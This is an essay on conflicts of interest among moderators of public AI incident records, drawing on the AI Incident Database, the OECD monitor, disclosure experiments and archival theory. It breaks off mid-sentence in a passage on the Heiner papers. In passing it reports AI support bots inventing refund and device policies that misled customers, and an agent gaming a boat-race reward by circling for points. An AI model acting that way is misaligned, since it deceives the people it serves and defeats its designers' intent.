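# Keeping crowd-sourced records of AI behavior trustworthy when moderators are interested parties

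## Public records of AI behavior and the people who keep them

An AI incident repository is a public collection of reports about what AI systems did after deployment. The reports include news articles, court filings, official notices, social media posts and chat transcripts, and are usually sorted by event. One of the largest repositories, the AI Incident Database, began in 2018 as a spreadsheet kept by the machine learning researcher Sean McGregor. It now covers robotaxi crashes, voice-cloning scams, wrongful arrests that followed a facial recognition match, and legal briefs with invented citations.

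Moderators, whom some repositories call editors, administrators or curators, decide what a public record of AI behavior includes and how to describe it. They often work for, compete with, fund or campaign against the companies that appear in the record. Their stake in its contents raises the questions of whether outsiders can trust the record and which rules and technical safeguards would help.

Here, a "report" is one piece of source material about an AI system's behavior, such as a newspaper article or a posted transcript. An "entry" is the repository's summary of one event, which moderators write from one or more reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls an entry an "incident ID". Anyone can check a report against its original, but an entry has no original to check because its writer relied on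 both the reports and their own judgment.

### What people use them for

McGregor took the idea from aviation, where investigators archive accidents so the whole industry can learn from them. Companies were supposed to contribute reports of their own failures, but they mostly have not. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) attributes this to product liability, because a plaintiff's lawyer would ask to see any frank internal account of what an AI product did wrong. The firms that understand a failure best therefore have the strongest reason not to write it down, and the repositories depend on what others publish, mainly journalism.

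The AI Incident Database does not serve its original purpose of helping engineers learn from past failures very well, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), which reviewed 962 entries and 4,743 reports. Moderators had tagged 163 reports as responses to an incident, but only five met the database's own definition of a response, and even these lacked the technical detail an engineer would need to avoid the same mistake. Richards and colleagues argue that the database is instead valuable as evidence of who answers for harm and who stays silent. If they are right, each entry matters more than the database's founder planned, because anyone asking which companies face up to the harm they cause needs the company's name, which an engineer looking for patterns of failure can do without.

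*Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports more than 400,000 active users for 2025 and lists central banks, intergovernmental organizations, compliance startups and educators among those who rely on the database. The AI Incident Tracker also builds on it, using language models to classify the database's reports under five taxonomies for policymakers and researchers (MIT, *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). An event that the database's moderators rejected will therefore be missing from the tracker too.

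### The main kinds of repository

The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) are edited databases. Both accept submissions from the public, have editors read each one and decide what to do with it, and make their data available for free.

Software does most of this work at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs a news monitor for AI incidents. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the procedure:

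1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on the ones that touch on AI.
2. A small OpenAI model discards events that look irrelevant. A larger one labels the remainder as incidents, where harm occurred, or hazards, where it plausibly could.
3. The models then classify the individual articles, and the most common label among them becomes the label of the event.
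4. Another OpenAI model writes the title, the summary and details such as the type of harm, working from three articles that the system picks by the rank of the outlet in its country.
5. The same model compares the new event with the ten most similar ones already listed and decides whether it belongs with any of them.

The OECD says in one passage that its monitor finds about ten incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it finds about thirty. By early December 2026 the monitor listed roughly 19,565. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit reports. Although the monitor is automated, people still make a moderator's choices when they pick the models, write the definitions and rank the news outlets. The choice of model is not neutral, because the published method uses OpenAI's models to sort news that can concern OpenAI, such as a December 2 item about a lawsuit against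 the company over ChatGPT's training data.

Voting leaderboards collect preferences instead of events. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operator turns many such votes into a ranking. The operator also decides which models may enter and which votes to throw out, and a company can gain from either decision. User forums are less structured. People post transcripts and complaints, volunteers or company staff remove what breaks the rules, and usually nobody writes the posts up as entries. The edited databases use forums mostly as a source of reports.

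### One submission, step by step

At 11:31 a.m. on November 9, 2026, a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, moved left to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. It was the first day of the service. Nobody was hurt, and the city suspended the buses and published a notice. The crash is now Incident 1825 in the AI Incident Database, and it can illustrate how a submitted report becomes an entry under the database's current guide, Version 2, dated October 1, 2026.

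Whoever submits a report to the AI Incident Database fills in its web address, original title, author, dates and full text. Atherton and McGregor treat this as preserving evidence. A moderator may remove menus and advertisements but must not paraphrase or tidy the report's text. Submissions then wait for review. The database's *Apps and Summaries* page links to a view of them and to a list of incident reports that may have problems.

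To apply the inclusion test, a moderator checks that there was a specific event, that an AI system can be identified, that the system helped cause the harm, that the harm or credible near miss went beyond ordinary inconvenience, and that at least one source supports the essentials. A collision involving an automated driving system ordinarily counts. Under the guide, a robot that detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down usually hasn't had a near miss, because a built-in safeguard worked, but it has if a bystander had to cut the power. To judge causation, the moderator considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. Material that fails the test may still be recorded as an "issue", meaning a hazard with no qualifying event behind it.

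Moderators have to decide which reports belong to the same incident. If the city publishes the results of its investigation, they will go under Incident 1825 as another report, and so would a lawsuit over the same crash. A second crash is harder to place. The guide calls a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm a "variant", but it also lets moderators open a new entry when grouping the events would hide something important about one of them. A coordinated campaign can have one entry for the whole and further entries for its parts. The number of entries under a company's name therefore depends partly on these decisions.

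Moderators give each incident a title in the past tense and a description of about 500 characters, leaving out motives and moral judgments. They use "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims still in dispute, and state an event directly once the institution involved admits it. The title of Incident 1825 begins "Autonomous a2z ROii Bus Struck Roadside Stone Wall", with no hedge, which fits this practice because the city itself announced the collision. The make of the bus does not appear in the city's notice as reproduced on the database's front page, so a moderator evidently added it from another source. The addition is harmless, but it shows that an entry can contain information missing from the report displayed beneath it.

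Four tag fields in each entry record who developed the system, who deployed it, who was harmed and which systems were involved. The guide forbids guessing the developer from market share or the style of an output. Tags come from one shared registry, and the database totals them on a page for each company, so a missing tag lowers that company's count. Sometimes the registry lists the same company twice under slightly different names, and a moderator can merge the two tags. Merging rewrites every entry that used the discarded tag, and nobody can undo it through the ordinary interface.

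New reports about an event can arrive for years. Moderators should rewrite the description only when the new facts change the essentials, and should leave a note if they change what counts as part of the event. If nothing turns out to support the claim that AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the entry.

A moderator can admit a report, set the boundary of an event, word and tag the entry, and merge or delete records. Atherton and McGregor describe their rules as defaults, which moderators may set aside when strict application would make an entry less accurate, less legible or less fair to the evidence. This discretion is sensible because no set of rules could foresee everything AI systems do, but it makes the quality of the record depend on the people who apply the rules.

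### How few people do it

Few people keep these records. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *About* page listed two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor. It credited Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 156 from all anonymous contributors combined and 93 from Khoa Lam, a former data editor. McGregor (2026) listed only Atherton as the editing team in the closing credits of a May talk, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*.

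Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, records that incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July, so his 902 would be about 56 percent of the total. This share is approximate because the numbering includes retired duplicates. His share of reports is similar, since the About page credits him with 3,336 and McGregor's mid-May total was 6,173. By mid-November, the newest entry on the database's front page was Incident 1828.

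*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) drew on more than 750 incidents. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the database's data in March 2025, they found that a handful of people had each submitted hundreds of reports, while most submitters had sent in just one. The top submitters were current or former editors, so the person who finds an event is often also one of the few people who can decide whether it belongs in the database.

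Atherton is open about how his own curiosity shapes the database. Of the 148 incident numbers added between May and July 2026, at least fifteen concern Kosovo. After noticing reports of manipulated election videos there, he went back through the local press and collected earlier cases that foreign media had passed over. He warns readers not to take the cluster as a measure of how often such harm occurs in Kosovo.

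These numbers show that the record depends on one person's judgment, not that it is biased. The Kosovo search probably made the record fairer, since English-language reporting and wealthy countries are likely to be overrepresented, according to the guide. A single experienced moderator may also apply the rules more consistently than a crowd would. To show bias, someone would have to compare what Atherton admitted with what he could have admitted, company by company, and find that the differences consistently favored some companies over others. Dependence on one moderator makes this comparison hard because there is rarely a second opinion on record. A pilot study for the MIT tracker suggests a way to get one. Two expert reviewers read incident reports independently, and the study compared eight language models with the human readers. Reviewers could do the same for a sample of admissions and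 rejections with existing technology.

The database is also short of money. In January 2026 McGregor invited firms that sell governance, risk and compliance services to become sponsors, and the first benefit offered was "direct input into the development of the database". That might mean only suggesting new features, but a sponsor whose customers include companies in the record could hope for more influence.

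### The refund rule nobody wrote

In a hypothetical case, a shop's chatbot tells a customer that opened goods qualify for a full refund, a policy the chatbot made up. The customer posts the transcript online, adding that the shop refused to pay, and someone submits the post to a repository. One of the repository's three moderators works for the company that developed the chatbot.

Under the AI Incident Database's guide, this case is much harder to decide than the bus. A chatbot's answer does not qualify just because it is false, so the moderator has to look for a consequence, such as somebody relying on it. There is a financial loss if the customer bought the goods because of the promise, but probably only a product error if the customer noticed the mistake before spending anything. The evidence is also weak. The guide ranks firsthand social media posts last among its four kinds of source,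 and accepts one when it is the only direct evidence and someone can preserve or corroborate it.

Each of the six powers leaves room for at least two choices that a moderator could defend:

| Power | A choice that suits the developer | A choice that suits its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Admit | Reject the post, since nothing in it proves a loss | Admit it, since the customer describes relying on the answer |
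| Set the boundary | One entry for every customer who got the same false answer | A separate entry for each customer with a documented loss |
| Word | "Allegedly Gave Inaccurate Refund Information" | "Allegedly Invented Refund Rule" |
| Tag | Leave the developer field blank, since the post mentions only the shop | Look for a second source that identifies the developer |
| Merge | Put off merging two tags for the developer, so that its count stays split | Merge them now, so that the count is whole |
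| Delete | Remove the entry when the shop disputes the transcript | Keep it and note the dispute |

The moderator who works for the developer could make every choice in the middle column in good faith, and a colleague with no ties to anyone could make the same ones. An outsider reading the finished entry could not tell which of them had made those choices. Atherton and McGregor list five biases that moderators should guard against, including a readiness to believe weak allegations that fit an existing opinion of a company. Their list does not include a moderator's own financial stake.

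The developer tag is the most awkward of the six. This moderator knows who built the chatbot because they work for the developer. But under the guide, moderators may record only what a source establishes, and the customer's post mentions only the shop. The moderator therefore has to leave the field blank, which is also what someone protecting their employer would do.

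## When a moderator is an interested party

The moderator who leaves the developer field blank has followed the guide but still has a conflict of interest, because the term describes a person's situation regardless of how they act.

### What counts as a conflict of interest

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. His *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), which is about physicians and medical researchers, separates two kinds of interest. The primary interest is whatever a person's role obliges them to serve, such as a patient's health or the validity of a study. A secondary interest is something else the person wants, such as income. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which the secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgments about the primary one. The Institute of Medicine's later definition,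 quoted in a casebook hosted by the US Office of Research Integrity, requires only a risk of undue influence, so nobody has to show that such influence usually occurs.

A moderator's primary interest is an accurate and fair record, which they owe to readers and to the people and companies named in it. Their secondary interests, such as wanting to keep a job, are mostly innocent and become a problem only when they influence what goes into an entry. Conflict-of-interest rules tend to focus on money because it is easy to count, but other interests can do as much damage.

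Some conflicts are trivial. Thompson judged their severity by how much the person stands to gain, how close the tie is, how much discretion they have, how much harm a bad judgment would do and whether anyone reviews it. The conflict in the refund case is severe by most of these measures. The moderator's livelihood is involved, the moderator still holds the job, the rules leave many choices open, and a reader of the finished entry cannot review those choices.

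A conflict of interest is a stake in the outcome, while bias is a slant in a moderator's judgments, though people often use the terms as synonyms. A moderator with a conflict can still judge evenly, and one with no stake can be biased, for instance because they read only English-language news. Asking about a moderator's circumstances can reveal a conflict, but finding a bias requires comparing their decisions.

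A strong opinion differs from an interest. A moderator who thinks chatbots should never handle refunds is no better or worse off if a colleague rejects the entry. Atherton and McGregor tell moderators who may be favoring their prior beliefs to ask what evidence would change the classification and to look for contrary reporting. This advice helps moderators who want to be right, but it protects less well against one who would lose income by being right. Opinions can also turn into interests, as when a moderator has built a career on predicting a certain kind of failure and then has to decide whether it occurred.

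Expertise is not in itself a conflict of interest, but the same job often brings both. Someone who has built customer service chatbots can judge better than most people whether a model invented a refund rule or repeated one from an outdated document. They are also more likely than most to work for a company that sells these chatbots.

Moderators will sometimes tag the wrong company by accident because two names look alike. These mistakes should help and hurt companies more or less at random. If one moderator's mistakes kept helping the same company, accident would no longer be a good explanation.

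### The interests around AI records

Six kinds of interest come up repeatedly:

| Interest | What the moderator could gain or lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Salary, promotion, shares | A developer's employee decides whether its chatbot's mistake counts |
| Funding | The next grant or sponsorship | A repository words an entry about its own sponsor |
| Competition | Customers or standing | An engineer at one laboratory describes a rival's failure |
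| Litigation | Damages, fees, the outcome of a case | An expert witness for the plaintiffs edits the entry on their lawsuit |
| Advocacy | Influence, donations, a change in the law | A campaigner for a ban decides whether a near miss qualifies |
| Personal reputation | Credit, or being proved right | A researcher rules on a failure they predicted |

Such interests are common among people who know this field. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's About page listed three voting directors. One is affiliated with consultancies in fair lending and AI risk management and is also a leading contributor of incident reports. Another heads Veraitech and advises on testing AI systems, and the third co-founded an AI company that Salesforce bought. The Digital Safety Research Institute, where the page lists McGregor as a director, gives the database substantial support. The major incident contributors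 include one person listed under Google and another who used to work at Microsoft. None of this suggests that anyone distorted an entry, and readers can learn of these ties because the database published them.

Several of these interests do not favor any particular company. A consultant who sells advice on AI risk, a researcher with a grant to study AI harm and an insurer that covers it may all do somewhat better if failures look frequent and serious, while developers as a group do better if failures look rare. Either interest would mainly affect how readily a moderator admits an event, so it would raise or lower every company's count together. Someone who checked only whether the record treats companies equally would miss this bias.

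The direction in which an interest biases a moderator is also harder to predict than the table implies. An employee who worries about looking biased may be harsher on their own employer than a stranger would be. A moderator's stake is a reason to check their decisions, but it isn't enough to tell which side those decisions favored.

### Hard cases

In April 2025 a user of Cursor, an AI coding assistant made by the company Anysphere, noticed that logging in on one machine ended the session on another. Customer support replied in an email signed "Sam" that Cursor was designed for one device per subscription. Fortune reported that Sam was a bot and the policy did not exist. The user had complained on r/cursor, the Reddit forum about the product, where other users said they were canceling their subscriptions. Moderators then locked the thread and removed the original post, according to *Company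 apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025). The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua also attributes the deletion to r/cursor's moderators.

It is unclear whether any of those moderators worked for Anysphere. If one did, they had a serious conflict of interest, because they helped decide whether to keep up a thread that was losing their employer customers. Volunteers with no tie to the company would have had a much smaller stake, perhaps only a liking for the product. They might also have had a decent reason to remove the thread, since it was spreading news of a policy that did not exist, but an employee could have given the same reason. The removal alone therefore doesn't show whether a moderator had a conflict of interest. To make that clear, a forum would have to publish who its moderators work for.

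The AI Incident Database recorded the event as *Incident 1039*. Its description covers the bot, the invented policy and the cancellations but omits the post's removal. Journalists had reported the story, so the deletion did little damage to the record. If moderators had removed a complaint that no journalist had noticed, there might have been nothing left to submit to the database.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, keeps a public list of examples of specification gaming, in which an AI system satisfies the literal terms of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. In one well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. DeepMind builds AI systems and competes with other companies that do, so Thompson's conditions apply. The conflict seems mild, though, because many of the examples come from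 papers by the researchers whose systems misbehaved, including some at DeepMind, and appearing on the list does a laboratory very little harm. The conflict would become more serious if regulators or customers started comparing laboratories by their number of examples, even if Krakovna's job and conduct stayed the same.

The interested party behind FrontierMath was its funder, OpenAI. The research group Epoch AI introduced this test of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, but its contract barred Epoch from disclosing the arrangement until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a score of about 25 percent on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. When they and others complained in January 2025, Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, replied that the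 group had been wrong not to be more transparent and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping back a separate set to check results independently.

Epoch's reply addressed two issues, the validity of the measurement and disclosure to contributors. The held-back problems protect the measurement, because they would show whether a model did well only on questions its maker had seen. They don't help contributors who might have refused to work on a test that OpenAI was paying for. Those contributors needed to know about the funding before they started writing problems. A repository that disclosed a company's funding a year after taking it would have the same difficulty with its volunteers.

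An advocacy group that collects users' accounts of harm may not owe anyone impartiality. Suppose a group gathers stories from people who say a chatbot worsened their mental illness, and publishes the most striking ones to win support for a new law. If it presents them as campaign material, it has an interest but arguably no conflict, since nobody has relied on it for a balanced selection. It does have a conflict if it calls the collection a database and invites researchers to count the cases. Moderators of other records can use the accounts in either case, with care. Atherton and McGregor already tell moderators to consider whether a source is the developer, the deployer, the harmed party, a regulator, an opponent or a journalist.

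The definition fits least well when the moderator is a language model. The OECD's incident monitor uses the OpenAI models GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3-mini. GPT-4o does not earn a salary or own shares, so it has no secondary interest in Thompson's sense when it labels a story about OpenAI. OpenAI, which trained the model, does have one. If the model is lenient toward OpenAI, by design or by accident, it has a bias that benefits an interested supplier. The OECD does not describe any check for this in its published method.

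Such a check would take little work. Reviewers could change only the company's name in a few hundred news stories about AI failures and see whether the labels change. Running the same stories through models from several developers would show whether each model favors its own developer or all of them favor famous companies. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also publishes a short AI-written explanation of why an event counts as an incident or hazard. Reviewers could compare the explanations for similar events at different companies, though only for events that the models classified as incidents or hazards.

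### Should only disinterested people moderate?

A simple answer to all of this would be to keep interested people away from the record. The argument goes like this:

1. Moderators make choices that the rules leave open, and these choices affect what readers believe about a company.
2. A stake in the result pulls such choices toward the moderator's own interest, often without the moderator noticing.
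3. Readers cannot see this pull in a finished entry, so they cannot correct for it.
4. There are enough competent people without a stake to do the work.
5. Therefore, only disinterested people should moderate.

The refund case supports the claims about open choices and about what readers can see. A good deal of psychological research supports the claim that interests influence people without their noticing. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) describe a doctor who is unsure which treatment is best, sincerely tries to work it out, and concludes that it could well be the profitable one. They argue that this is more common than a doctor knowingly prescribing a worse treatment for the money. Less than a month before the energy company Enron filed for bankruptcy in 2001, 11 of the 16 stock analysts who followed it still recommended buying its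 shares, and many of them may likewise have believed their own advice. Moderators also make judgments that have no clear answer, such as choosing between "allegedly" and "reportedly" when both are defensible.

Robertson (2011) found that laypeople's performance depended more on having an unbiased advisor than on anything else, and that laypeople were poor judges of when they needed one. If readers of a repository are similar, they will not look for a disinterested record themselves, so someone has to provide one.

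Qualified moderators with no stake in AI are hard to find, because people who can tell whether a model caused a harm have usually learned how at an AI company, a consultancy, a university department with industry grants or a campaign group. A rule against everyone with a professional tie to AI would probably disqualify both of the AI Incident Database's incident editors, and would favor applicants who don't disclose their ties. Even a retired engineer with no investments may want to protect former colleagues or defend past predictions.

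This reply is convincing against a total ban, but interests can still matter even if everyone has them, because having a stake in something is different from having a stake in the entry under discussion. A Google employee has no obvious interest in whether a bus in Toyooka hit a wall, but has a large one in how the database describes a death that a family blames on Google's chatbot. A narrower rule is therefore still justified, under which nobody makes the final decision on an entry in which they have a material stake. Even a small team can often follow this rule if its members have different employers, although recusal (standing aside from a decision) becomes awkward when there are only two of them.

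However, the narrower rule only covers employers, competitors and lawsuits, which concern particular entries. It cannot remove a general interest in AI looking dangerous or safe, because it applies to every entry. To counter that interest, a repository would need moderators with differing interests, or outsiders who check where it sets the threshold.

If interests mostly influence people without their noticing, as Cain and Banker argue, an honest moderator has as much reason as anyone to want a colleague to make the decision. Some honest people resent rules like this because the rules seem to treat them as suspects on account of a few dishonest colleagues, a complaint that would be fair if the rules were accusations.

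### What disclosure does

Disclosure requires less of everyone. The moderator states the interest and continues moderating, and readers make allowances for it. Disclosure is popular partly because it takes almost no effort and excludes no one. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest relies on it.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test whether disclosing a conflict of interest works. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made each one an advisor or an estimator. Advisors examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators received an advisor's written suggestion of each jar's value, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three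 feet away. They earned more the closer they came to the true amount. In one group, advisors also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, advisors earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In one of these two, the estimator also saw a note disclosing this incentive, in large bold type right below the suggestion.

| Average per jar | Shared interest | Conflict, undisclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
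|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Excess over the advisor's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimator's error, in either direction | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisors' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the warning discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but disclosure had raised the advice by $4. Their estimates were less accurate, and they seem to have earned less, although the difference in earnings narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

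Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons. Advisors may feel less guilty about exaggerating once the estimator has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Advisors may also expect the estimator to discount their advice, and raise the number to compensate.

The jars held $18.16 on average, so the average guess in the disclosed group was almost exactly right. People tended to undervalue the jars, and the inflated advice happened to cancel that out on average, although individual guesses were still further off. Cain acknowledges this problem and describes a second experiment without it, in which 261 people took part as advisors or estimators. The estimators had to estimate the sale prices of four houses near the university, and advisors who had to disclose how they were paid copied out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisors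 who shared the estimator's interest suggested about $204,000 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $255,000. A later replication again found that disclosure made the advice worse, but found little or no effect on how estimators responded, so the effect on advisors is better established than the effect on estimators.

Disclosure can reduce bias when people are able to refuse the conflict. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisors helped a partner estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. When advisors could not avoid the conflict, disclosure backfired as before, raising the average overstatement from 29 dots to 92. In a second experiment, advisors could choose between being paid for their partner's accuracy and being paid more if the partner guessed far too high. Without disclosure, 63 percent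 chose the conflict, compared with 33 percent when they knew their partner would be told. Disclosure also made advice less biased on average, and the share of partners who got within ten dots of the right answer rose from 14 to 35 percent. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, 39 percent accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16 percent when disclosure was compulsory, and 23 percent when it was optional.

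This is a reason for a repository to ask about conflicts of interest early. A moderator can turn down a consulting contract from a developer, and a repository can turn down a sponsor, if they know in advance that they would have to publish the conflict. A moderator who already works for the developer cannot easily give up the job, and is closer to the advisors who could not avoid their conflict.

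Professional norms may also matter. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) argues that disclosing a conflict reminds people of what others expect from them. Volunteers playing financial advisors tended to give more biased advice after disclosing, while those playing medical advisors gave less biased advice. Real professionals in both fields also typically gave less biased advice after disclosing. Moderators of AI records have no established professional body. They might respond like the professionals if their repository has a clear rule that readers come first, but this isn't a safe assumption about an anonymous forum volunteer.

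Cain and Banker are skeptical of the favorable results because, they argue, the advisor in several of these experiments knew the right answer, so a wrong one was an obvious lie. For example, Church and Kuang (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions* that disclosure helped when the recipient of the advice could punish the advisor, but in their setup anyone who gave bad advice was certain to be penalized if the recipient requested it. The same objection applies to moderation, because a moderator who rejects the refund complaint for lack of proof has made a defensible choice, and no correct answer will be announced later to prove them wrong.

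Readers may do nothing with a disclosure. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a randomized trial at a medical journal, with 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts, in which only some reviewers received the authors' disclosures. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average ratings were 2.74 with the disclosures and 2.70 without. Even when authors had declared a conflict, ratings were slightly higher with the disclosures (2.96 versus 2.85), though the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The reviewers said that such conflicts mattered and believed they could correct for them. If expert reviewers do not adjust their judgment while reading a paper closely, a visitor who looks up one entry is unlikely to do so because of a biography on another page.

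*Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that readers can take short, conspicuous disclosures on blogs as a sign of the writer's expertise. A disclosure such as "Works on chatbots at the company concerned" might well have that effect on someone skimming an entry.

Disclosing an interest can put social pressure on fellow moderators that ordinary readers don't face. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who learned of an advisor's interest could trust the advice less and yet feel more pressure to follow it. If a moderator tells two colleagues, "I work for the developer, but I don't think this qualifies", the colleagues may hesitate to disagree because it could sound like an accusation of bias. Having moderators vote in writing before anyone speaks would probably reduce the pressure.

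The experiments give a repository little reason to expect that readers will correct for a moderator's interest once they know about it. They give more reason to expect that people will avoid some interests if they have to publish them. Disclosure also lets an auditor sort decisions by the moderator's employer and look for a pattern, though the experiments did not test this use. In *The paradox of disclosure*, Sah (2023) argues that policy should move from revealing conflicts to resolving them. For most repositories, that would mean changing who makes moderation decisions.

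Someone also has to read the disclosures and act on them. Bruton and Sacco, in *What's It To Me?*, point out that under US federal rules, officials at a researcher's own institution review that researcher's financial conflicts, and they question how well this protects science. At the AI Incident Database, the group overseeing itself would be even smaller, since its two incident editors also wrote its editorial guide.

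That guide has no rule on editors' own interests. Under it, moderators should record the affiliation of whoever submits a report and weigh the independence of every source. But editors don't have to declare their employers, clients or investments, or leave an entry to someone else when they have a stake in it. Disclosures about the database's people are mostly in the biographies on its About page, separate from the entries.

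Those biographies also go out of date. In July 2026 the page still described Helen Toner, an emeritus board member, as a director of OpenAI, a post she had left in November 2023. The mistake probably did no harm, since emeritus members have no say in running the database and it overstated a tie rather than hiding one. But if nobody updates the page when people leave companies, it will also omit the companies they join. The page lists three successive affiliations for one contributor, Sam Yoon, but gives most contributors a single undated one. A list of where people work now can't show whether the person behind a 2021 entry worked for the company named in it. To show that, the repository would have to record the moderator's interests with each decision, on the day they made it.

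## Choosing what to keep: archival theories of selection

Before moderators word or tag an entry, they decide whether the report behind it is worth keeping. Archivists call this decision appraisal and have argued about it for a century. An archive that keeps everything becomes too large to store or search, but whoever discards a record limits what later readers can find out. Much of the argument is about who should choose. The office that made the records knows them best but may have something to hide, while an archivist usually has less at stake but still has opinions about what matters.

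### Jenkinson's case against selection

Hilary Jenkinson worked at Britain's Public Record Office and published *A Manual of Archive Administration* in 1922, when the government had to decide what to do with the paperwork of the First World War. By one estimate, which appeared in The Spectator's *War Archives* (1922), the war documents were as bulky as everything the Record Office had accumulated over the centuries. Jenkinson still thought that archivists should not choose among them. Hohmann (2016), in *On Impartiality and Interrelatedness*, reconstructs the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

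1. Offices make records to get their business done, and keep them for their own reference.
2. People doing routine business are not trying to influence historians.
3. Their records are therefore impartial toward posterity. A letter in the file may contain lies, but the writer aimed them at the recipient.
4. The records of an office explain one another, so removing some changes what the rest mean.
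5. An archivist who keeps whatever seems historically important is choosing with posterity in mind, and cannot know what future historians will need.
6. Selection by archivists therefore destroys the impartiality that made the records valuable. Any weeding should happen earlier, in the office, for the office's own reasons.

Jenkinson let archivists discard exact duplicates and little else.

Whether the office or the archivist removes records, the removal changes the meaning of those left behind, and nobody can predict what historians will want. These are reasons to throw away less, but they don't show that the office would choose better than the archivist. Hohmann reports that W. Kaye Lamb, who ran Canada's national archives, thought administrators should not have sole discretion because they take a shorter view of history.

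The argument for letting the office select its own records is weakest where it assumes that the office is indifferent to posterity. Boles and Greene (1996), in *Et Tu Schellenberg?*, reply that senior officials, from US presidents to the presidents of small colleges, write with history in mind. Officials also purge files to remove unpleasant facts or other people's accomplishments. Boles and Greene add that Jenkinson acknowledged such problems in the 1937 edition of the *Manual* but did not work out what they meant for his principles. He also wanted archivists to see that administrators did not "destroy unreasonably", which brings the archivist's judgment back into selection. Cook (1999) notes that even in a volume published in Jenkinson's honor, leading archivists from Canada and Australia pointed out difficulties with this part of his work.

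AI companies fit Jenkinson's picture badly. If McGregor is right that product liability discourages firms from writing frank accounts of their failures, their engineers write with possible lawsuits in mind. If such a company also selected which records to keep, we would have to trust it to keep evidence that could be used against it.

Part of the idea still holds, though. A server log recorded automatically before anyone complained is better evidence of what a chatbot told a customer than the company's later statement, because nobody created the log for the dispute.

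### Schellenberg gives the choice to archivists

Theodore Schellenberg, of the US National Archives, had even more paper to deal with. According to Tschan's *A Comparison of Jenkinson and Schellenberg on Appraisal* (2002), the federal government created seven times as many records between 1930 and 1952 as it had from 1776 to 1930. Schellenberg called Jenkinson "an old fossil", and Jenkinson called Schellenberg's ideas on selection "dangerous". But they agreed about more than these remarks suggest, and in *Modern Archives* (1956) Schellenberg credited Australian archivists who knew Jenkinson's principles with bringing his own views into focus.

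Schellenberg held that selection turned records into archives. Records have a primary value for the office that made them and a secondary value for everyone else, and archivists should judge the secondary value, which can be evidential or informational. Records have evidential value for what they show about how an office was organized and did its work, and informational value for what they contain about the people, events and conditions it dealt with. A police force's memos on why it bought a facial recognition system would have evidential value, while its files on the people it arrested would have informational value.

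Evidential and informational value call for different treatment. Schellenberg's *The Appraisal of Modern Public Records* (1956) argues that an accountable government should keep some minimum of evidence about how it functioned, whether or not anyone has a foreseeable use for it. Informational value depends much more on what researchers want, and in *Informational Values* (1956) Schellenberg called it the main reason for keeping most modern public records. He did not claim that archivists could measure either value exactly, and he wrote that standards of appraisal can be little more than general principles and are never final.

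Boles and Greene recount a 1979 dispute over FBI case files in which the plaintiffs objected to letting FBI officials alone decide what to destroy. The courts agreed and directed the National Archives to work with scholars and others on a way to choose files for their historical value as well as their administrative use.

### The Heiner papers

In Queensland, Australia, the law already gave an archivist a say, but this did not help much. In 1989 a retired magistrate, Noel Heiner, began investigating the management of the John Oxley Youth Centre, a detention center. The state government stopped the inquiry early the next year and took charge of its papers. Peter Coyne, the center's manager, wanted to see the complaints about him in them. *Coyne breaks silence* (Griffith, 1994) reports that Coyne's solicitors notified the responsible department on February 8 and 15, 1990, of an impending legal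 case.

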